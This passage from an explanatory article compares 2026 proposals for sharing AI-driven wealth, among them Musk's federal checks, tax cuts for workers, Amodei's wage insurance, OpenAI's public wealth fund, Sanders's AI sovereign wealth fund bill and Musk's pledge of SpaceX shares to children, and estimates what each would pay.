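Musk's motive doesn't affect whether the checks would cause inflation or whether people will need them. Some politicians who favor a basic income are happy to have his help whatever his reasons. "Welcome on board," Representative Ilhan Omar of Minnesota told Semafor. Her colleague Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez doubted that Musk and Altman would pay the necessary taxes, a more useful objection because it concerns the plan's funding. Musk's motive is still a good reason to check his forecasts carefully, particularly when he gives few numbers.

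Musk's record also counts against the idea that he invented the plan in order to sell shares. He predicted a basic income in 2016, and the next year he said that he did not *wish* for a world that needed one, which would be an unlikely way to promote shares. In Paris in May 2024, he forecast a high income when he was worth $187 billion (Fortune, 2024), about a fifth of his fortune now.

But Musk already had a stake in the outcome. Tesla was working on self-driving cars in 2016, and he had been running xAI for eight months when he first spoke of a "high" income, in London. The record also does not show why he went from predicting the payment to recommending it in April 2026.

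Whether the checks would serve owners depends mostly on how large the checks are and who pays for them. Today, taxing owners to fund $50,000 checks would take about 87 percent of all income that does not go to employees, and no owner would propose such a tax out of self-interest. That income includes the earnings of the self-employed and the money needed to replace worn-out equipment, so much of it is not profit.

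If the economy were ten times as large and owners received 90 percent of all income, the same checks would take less than 5 percent of their income. That would be a very good deal for owners if it kept the public content. The checks would have to exceed $500,000 per adult to take half of owners' income.

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post suggests a way to make the payment grow with profits without raising tax rates. The government would estimate how much tax it would have collected from companies and investors without AI, then pay out 75 percent of anything above that as income to people. Suppose companies earned $40 trillion a year with AI instead of $4 trillion without it, and paid the full 21 percent corporate tax. The extra tax would be about $7.6 trillion, and three-quarters of that would give each American adult $21,000 a year. Companies usually pay less than the full rate, so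 the real payment would probably be smaller. Shareholders would still keep $31.6 trillion in profit after tax, ten times as much as without AI.

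## What other technology leaders and politicians proposed in 2026

Musk was one of several technology leaders and politicians who proposed ways to share the gains from AI in 2026. Some of the others would cut taxes for people with jobs. Others would pay an income only if AI causes lasting job losses, or would give the public shares in AI companies. The table compares their plans with Musk's. (Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced his while running for Congress.)

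| Who proposed it | What people would get | Who would pay | What would start it | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Federal checks of unstated size | Nobody, he says | Not stated | Posts and interviews |
| Vinod Khosla | No income tax on earnings under $100,000 | People with capital gains | The year 2030 | A suggestion to presidential candidates |
| Jeff Bezos | No income tax for the lower half of earners | Not stated | Not stated | An interview |
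| Andrew Yang | Lower taxes on work | AI companies | Not stated | An interview |
| Dario Amodei | Help to stay in work, then perhaps a long-term income | AI companies or people with capital gains | For the income, a large and permanent fall in demand for labor | An essay |
| Alex Bores | Direct payments | Users and owners of AI | AI displacing many workers | A campaign proposal |
| OpenAI | Returns from a public wealth fund | Undecided | Not stated | A policy paper |
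| Bernie Sanders | About $1,000 a year each at first | Shareholders of large AI companies | An act of Congress | A Senate bill |
| Donald Trump and JD Vance | Possibly dividends from small public stakes | AI companies that volunteer | Agreement with the companies | Talks |

### Cutting taxes on people who work

Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who expects a deflationary decade, wants the next presidential candidates to promise that "nobody pays income tax below $100,000 a year" from 2030. He would replace the revenue by taxing profits from selling shares and other assets (capital gains) at the same rates as wages, according to *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* (Gioino, 2026). The top federal rate is now 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on gains from most long-held investments, excluding an extra tax on high earners' investment income.

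Gioino estimates that households earning less than $100,000 pay at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year in federal income tax. That is far too high, because the richest tenth of taxpayers pay around 70 percent of the $2.6 trillion total. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives a more believable figure: people making $100,000 or less pay about 15 percent of the total, or roughly $390 billion.

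Raising $390 billion from a 17-point increase in the capital gains rate would require about $2.3 trillion a year in gains taxed at the top rate. Investors could avoid the increase by not selling. Gioino cites a study that found households gained about $116 trillion from 1954 to 2021 but reported less than a fifth of it on their tax returns. Khosla's plan probably would not be "tax neutral," as he calls it, unless the government also taxed gains on unsold assets.

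He would also have to decide how to tax people who earn just over $100,000. A single worker who earns $100,000 owes about $13,000 in federal income tax. If the exemption ended abruptly there, a one-dollar raise would cost her about $13,000. Exempting everyone's first $100,000 would solve this, but it would also give surgeons and executives a large tax cut and cost far more than $390 billion.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, proposed a smaller tax cut in May. He told CNBC that the lower half of earners should pay no federal income tax, because "zero is a better number than $1." That half earns less than about $54,000 a year and pays about 3 percent of the tax, according to CBS News' *Jeff Bezos says bottom half of U.S. earners should pay no federal*. Three percent of the $2.6 trillion total is $78 billion. *Jeff Bezos wants the bottom half of earners to pay zero* (Fore, 2026) puts the number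 of households that would benefit at 76 million, so the cut would average about $1,000 per household.

Bezos gave the example of a nurse who makes $75,000 and should save $12,000 a year in taxes. But a nurse on that salary is in the upper half of earners, so his proposal would not cut her taxes. She also owes only about $7,700 in federal income tax, so his $12,000 figure probably includes payroll taxes, which he did not propose to abolish. The Miami Herald reports that he did not explain how the government would replace the lost revenue.

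Neither tax cut would do much for people who lose their jobs to AI, the subject of Musk's April post, because someone with no income owes no income tax. Both would help people AI has pushed into lower-paid work, and Bezos's would cost the government very little.

Andrew Yang, who supported Musk's proposed checks in April, had told CNBC in March that the government should "try to stop taxing labor" and tax AI instead. *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’* (Angelo, 2026) reports his argument that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, and that the government should not discourage hiring when jobs are at risk. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software. Removing that tax would help workers who cost about as much as the software, but not those whom a much cheaper program can replace.

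A tax on AI could not replace the income tax soon, because AI developers' combined sales are a small fraction of the $2.6 trillion the income tax raises. It could perhaps pay for a modest cut in payroll taxes, but little would be left for tax cuts if it also had to fund an income for everyone.

Zak Kidd, who runs the AI company AskHumans, thinks AI is hard to tax because it is difficult to say where the software's work ends and a person's begins. He proposes taxing the tasks humanoid robots do. In his example, a hotel replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2. Even with a tax of $8 an hour, the hotel would save $18, so the tax would replace lost government revenue without saving the housekeeper's job.

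### An income that depends on lasting job losses

Unlike Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic treats an income for people without work as a last resort. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes first collecting better data on the jobs AI displaces, then using incentives to keep people employed. These include tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. If a programmer who earned $90,000 could find only a $50,000 job, insurance that covered half the loss would pay her $20,000 a year. She would receive the payment only while she worked, so it would encourage her to take the job.

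Amodei would add long-term income support only if displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor." Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund it. If a fifth of the American labor force, about 34 million people, received $30,000 a year, the program would cost about $1 trillion. Khosla would use the capital gains tax to pay for his tax cut, so the same revenue could not also fund Amodei's income support.

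The word "permanently" is a problem because nobody can tell at the time whether a fall in demand for labor is permanent. Unemployment was at or above 8 percent for three and a half years after the 2008 financial crisis, and many people feared the lost jobs were gone for good. By 2019 the rate was below 4 percent. If Congress waited for proof, people might spend years on wage insurance and training grants, which are little use when there are no jobs. A trigger tied to the unemployment rate would avoid that wait, and the payments could end if the rate fell.

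Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement with the essay and committed $200 million, though Fortune (2026) reported that it gave few details. The $200 million is about 60 cents per American, so it could pay for research and trials but not for a universal income.

Alex Bores calls his "AI dividend" an insurance policy. The payments would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers," according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). To pay for it, he would tax the use of AI, have the government take stakes in leading AI companies and cut tax breaks for AI investment that leads to less work.

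Bores wants Congress to pass the plan before it is needed, because he thinks it will be too late once people have lost their jobs and a few owners have most of the wealth. A commentator quoted by Semafor disagrees, calling it "fruitless" to debate a benefit the country cannot afford for a labor-market collapse that has not happened. But a program that starts only after a collapse costs almost nothing until then, so the affordability objection is much stronger against checks that would start now.

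### OpenAI's paper and Sam Altman's earlier plans

On April 6, eleven days before Musk's post, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the paper's suggestions for new revenue: higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, perhaps a special tax on "sustained AI-driven returns," and "taxes related to automated labor." The last phrase could mean a tax on robots or on any software that replaces a worker, and most economists would object more to a software tax.

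OpenAI's proposed fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns to citizens, The Decoder reports. But OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund, which is the main thing needed to estimate the payments. The proposed taxes are mainly meant to keep Social Security and health programs solvent as wages shrink.

OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay. Someone who works 32 hours instead of 40 for the same pay has to produce 25 percent more per hour for her employer to break even. AI could well make that possible in some office jobs. The shorter week would help only people who have a job. For those who lose one, OpenAI proposes safety-net programs that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

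OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), its web page about the paper. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers for grants of up to $100,000.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has changed his mind several times about what people should receive. He became interested in a basic income in 2016 and helped pay for the OpenResearch trial. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent of large companies' value, payable in shares, and a 2.5 percent tax on privately held land. He thought this could pay every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2024 he told the *All-In* podcast that "universal basic compute" might replace a basic income, TechSpot reports. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs a future AI model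 and could use, sell or give away that share.

Most people who needed to pay rent would have to sell their slice of computing, so it would be worth whatever AI companies and other buyers offered. A fixed amount of computing per person could quickly lose value as chips improved, while a fixed percentage of a growing total would behave more like a share in an AI company. The government could get a similar result more simply by giving people shares or money.

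The 2026 wealth fund resembles Altman's 2021 plan but omits its tax rates. Altman was also more active in private than the paper suggests. According to Fortune (2026), he pitched a government ownership stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders announced his bill, and later discussed the idea with Sanders. OpenAI would lose much less from a small voluntary stake than from the one Sanders wants.

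### Sanders's 50 percent stake

Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. The bill, which is separate from his annual tax on billionaires, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. A company with 100 million shares, for example, could issue another 100 million to the fund, which would give the public half of the company. Someone who had owned 1 percent would then own half a percent.

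*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says seven commissioners would control the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that harm the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two, so SpaceX would presumably have to make xAI a separate company again.

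The argument for taking half is that AI companies trained their models on other people's books, videos and conversations. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* quotes Altman saying that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience." This is a good reason for the public to receive something, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount. The companies also needed chips, power stations and engineers, and their investors took the risk of paying for them.

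Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. That threshold is low enough to include many companies besides the largest. If sales are the only test, a startup would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock as soon as its annual sales passed $200 million. Investors would pay less for young AI companies if they expected to lose half their shares when the business succeeded, and Congress could not easily convince them that a "one-time" tax would never return.

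Ordinary shareholders would pay too. A retiree with $30,000 of AI shares in her pension fund would lose about $15,000 and receive about $1,000 a year from the public fund. Most households have far less than that in AI companies, so their payments from the fund would exceed their losses much sooner.

Sanders's proposed fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who relied on its payments would receive less. His office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not end up with less than it had before the tax.

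### Trump, Vance and Musk's reply

President Trump also wants the public to own part of the AI companies, but through voluntary deals. He said in June that if companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich," Fortune reported. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) said industry sources expected stakes of 1 to 5 percent.

Vice President JD Vance said in a podcast that Trump thinks of such stakes as a kind of sovereign wealth fund, Digital Today reports. Vance argued that AI companies might create several trillion dollars of value over the next 10 to 20 years and that tax policy alone would not spread enough of it to workers.

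A small stake would add little to what taxes already collect. The corporate income tax takes up to 21 percent of a company's profit, and a shareholder with a 5 percent stake has a claim on 5 percent of what is left. That is about 4 percent of the original profit, so Congress could raise the same amount by increasing the tax rate by four points. Vance's argument is better for companies that don't make much profit yet, because their shares are already valuable but the corporate tax collects nothing until they make a profit.

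Owning shares could also change how the government treats AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial reason to help them grow, which fits Trump's preference for light regulation. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that a stake might instead let the White House regulate the companies' research more actively. A president might do both, protecting a company's profits while telling it what to build. Sanders's commission would have a similar conflict, because blocking a profitable but harmful product would reduce everyone's dividend.

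The American Bazaar quotes Musk's June 20 reply on X, which began, "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury." He was probably comparing this with public stakes, which Sanders, Trump and Vance had all been promoting that month.

The federal checks Musk prefers have some advantages over a wealth fund, because the Treasury could send them without valuing private companies, appointing commissioners or giving politicians votes in AI laboratories. Recipients might notice no difference, since the government would also pay a fund's dividend, but the plans differ in where the money comes from. A fund passes on profits or sells shares to private buyers, so the government does not need to create new money. Musk, who is one of the largest shareholders, would leave the shares with their present owners and has not identified another source of funds.

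### How a wealth fund pays out

Alaska's Permanent Fund is the usual American example. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties to go into the fund, and legislators cannot spend that principal. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Each year, legislators can spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years, divided between public services and the dividend.

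The fund holds more than $80 billion. Five percent of that is at least $4 billion, or about $5,400 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people. The 2025 dividend was only $1,000, because legislators used most of the money to run the state.

For any fund that pays everyone equally,

yearly payment per person = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ number of people.

Sanders expects his fund to be worth $7 trillion. A 5 percent payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans if all of it went to payments. But Sanders also wants the fund to support education, health care and housing. If Congress divided the money as Alaska did in 2025, each person would get less than $200. Voluntary stakes of 1 to 5 percent in the same companies would pay each person between $21 and $103.

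None of these would provide a high income. To pay every adult $50,000 a year, a fund that paid out 5 percent of its value annually would need $270 trillion, almost nine times the yearly output of the US economy and several times the value of all American companies' shares. A fund that started with $7 trillion could reach that size only if AI made the companies in it almost 40 times as valuable.

Sanders's fund might also struggle to pay 5 percent. Alaska can sell a little of everything it owns, but an AI fund would have most of its money in a few companies. Many of those companies pay no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5 percent of its shares each year, it would have about 60 percent of them left after ten years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose quickly enough, but each sale would reduce the commission's votes.

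Averaging the fund's value over several years, as Alaska does, would at least make the payments steadier. If AI shares fell by half after four good years, a payment based on the current value would drop from $1,030 to $515, while one based on the five-year average would drop only to about $930. If prices stayed low, the averaged payment would keep falling for four more years, giving people time to adjust.

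The fund OpenAI proposes would invest across the economy, which is safer. But it would pay less if AI companies earned most of the economy's profits, which is when people would most need the money. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, wants to study funds modeled on Alaska's and Norway's. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* suggests that their dividend formulas may have to change with conditions.

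### The SpaceX shares and Trump Accounts

On October 19, Musk wrote on X that he would give every child in the United States one of his SpaceX shares in 2027, and that the gift "will be the first of many." CBS News' *Elon Musk says he plans to give a SpaceX share* reports that he did not explain how he would distribute them. According to Nitzberg, Musk made the pledge after an exchange with Anthropic about its plans to set aside shares for public benefit, in which he urged the company to give shares directly to the public.

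Forbes published an article that day with a headline about Musk "Giving Out SpaceX Shares As 'Universal Basic Income' Becomes A Major Proposal" for dealing with AI. Forbes probably meant that the gift came while politicians were discussing basic income, not that the shares are a basic income. The article's summary, reproduced in MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026), calls the gift a step toward "universal basic capital," which means giving everyone a stake in productive assets. That description is more accurate, since a single share pays no regular income.

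Musk's promised gift of SpaceX shares to every child in America would be worth more than $10 billion, according to *Billionaire Elon Musk says he'll give every kid in America shares* (Burleigh, 2026). That is about $140 for each of 73 million children. Musk had 4.8 billion SpaceX shares when the company went public in June, so he would be giving away about 1.5 percent of them. Even if SpaceX paid out 5 percent of its value annually, each child would receive about $7 a year.

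Like the $1,000 that the government deposits in Trump Accounts, the new savings accounts for children, the shares would give children capital rather than an allowance. Every child would get a share, including those born before 2025, who do not get the $1,000. The accounts carry less risk because they can hold only low-cost funds that track American stocks until the child turns 18, so Musk could not put a SpaceX share into one. He could sell the shares and contribute cash, as Michael and Susan Dell are doing with $250 for each of 25 million children, or he would need another way to reach millions of families.

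If the government's $1,000 grew by 6 percent a year after inflation, an 18-year-old would have about $2,850. A $140 share that grew at the same rate would be worth about $400. Neither amount would support someone who could not find work.

Musk's pledge to give SpaceX shares to every US child fits poorly with his advice to Ray Dalio in December 2025 that nobody needs to save for a future without poverty. It does not really contradict his June preference for Treasury checks, because a private gift is not government policy. He also seems to dislike intermediaries in both cases, since he wanted the Treasury to pay people directly and Anthropic to hand its shares directly to the public. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, points to another possible motive, that technology companies were trying to win over an increasingly skeptical public.

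### Bills and public opinion by December 2026

By early December, none of these plans had become law. Roll Call considered Sanders's wealth fund unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. A bill from Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, similar to Khosla's and Bezos's ideas, would exempt the first $75,000 of a married couple's income from tax. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

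The administration was still discussing stakes in AI companies in early July, and would probably need Congress's permission to hold them. It already owns about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which it acquired in 2025 largely in exchange for grants that Congress had approved for chip factories. Most AI developers have not received such grants, so the same method would not work for them.

Economists have also begun to compare the options. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers scenarios with different mixes of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a rising share of income for owners of capital. Each scenario calls for a different plan. Wage insurance suits a country where people lose good jobs but can find lower-paid ones, and a wealth fund suits one where profits rise at the expense of wages,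 even if few people are unemployed.

Older polls suggest that Americans are divided about a basic income. In 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 45 percent of adults favored paying every adult $1,000 a month and 54 percent opposed it. In a 2017 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 percent supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. About 80 percent of those supporters wanted the companies that profit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, while fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.
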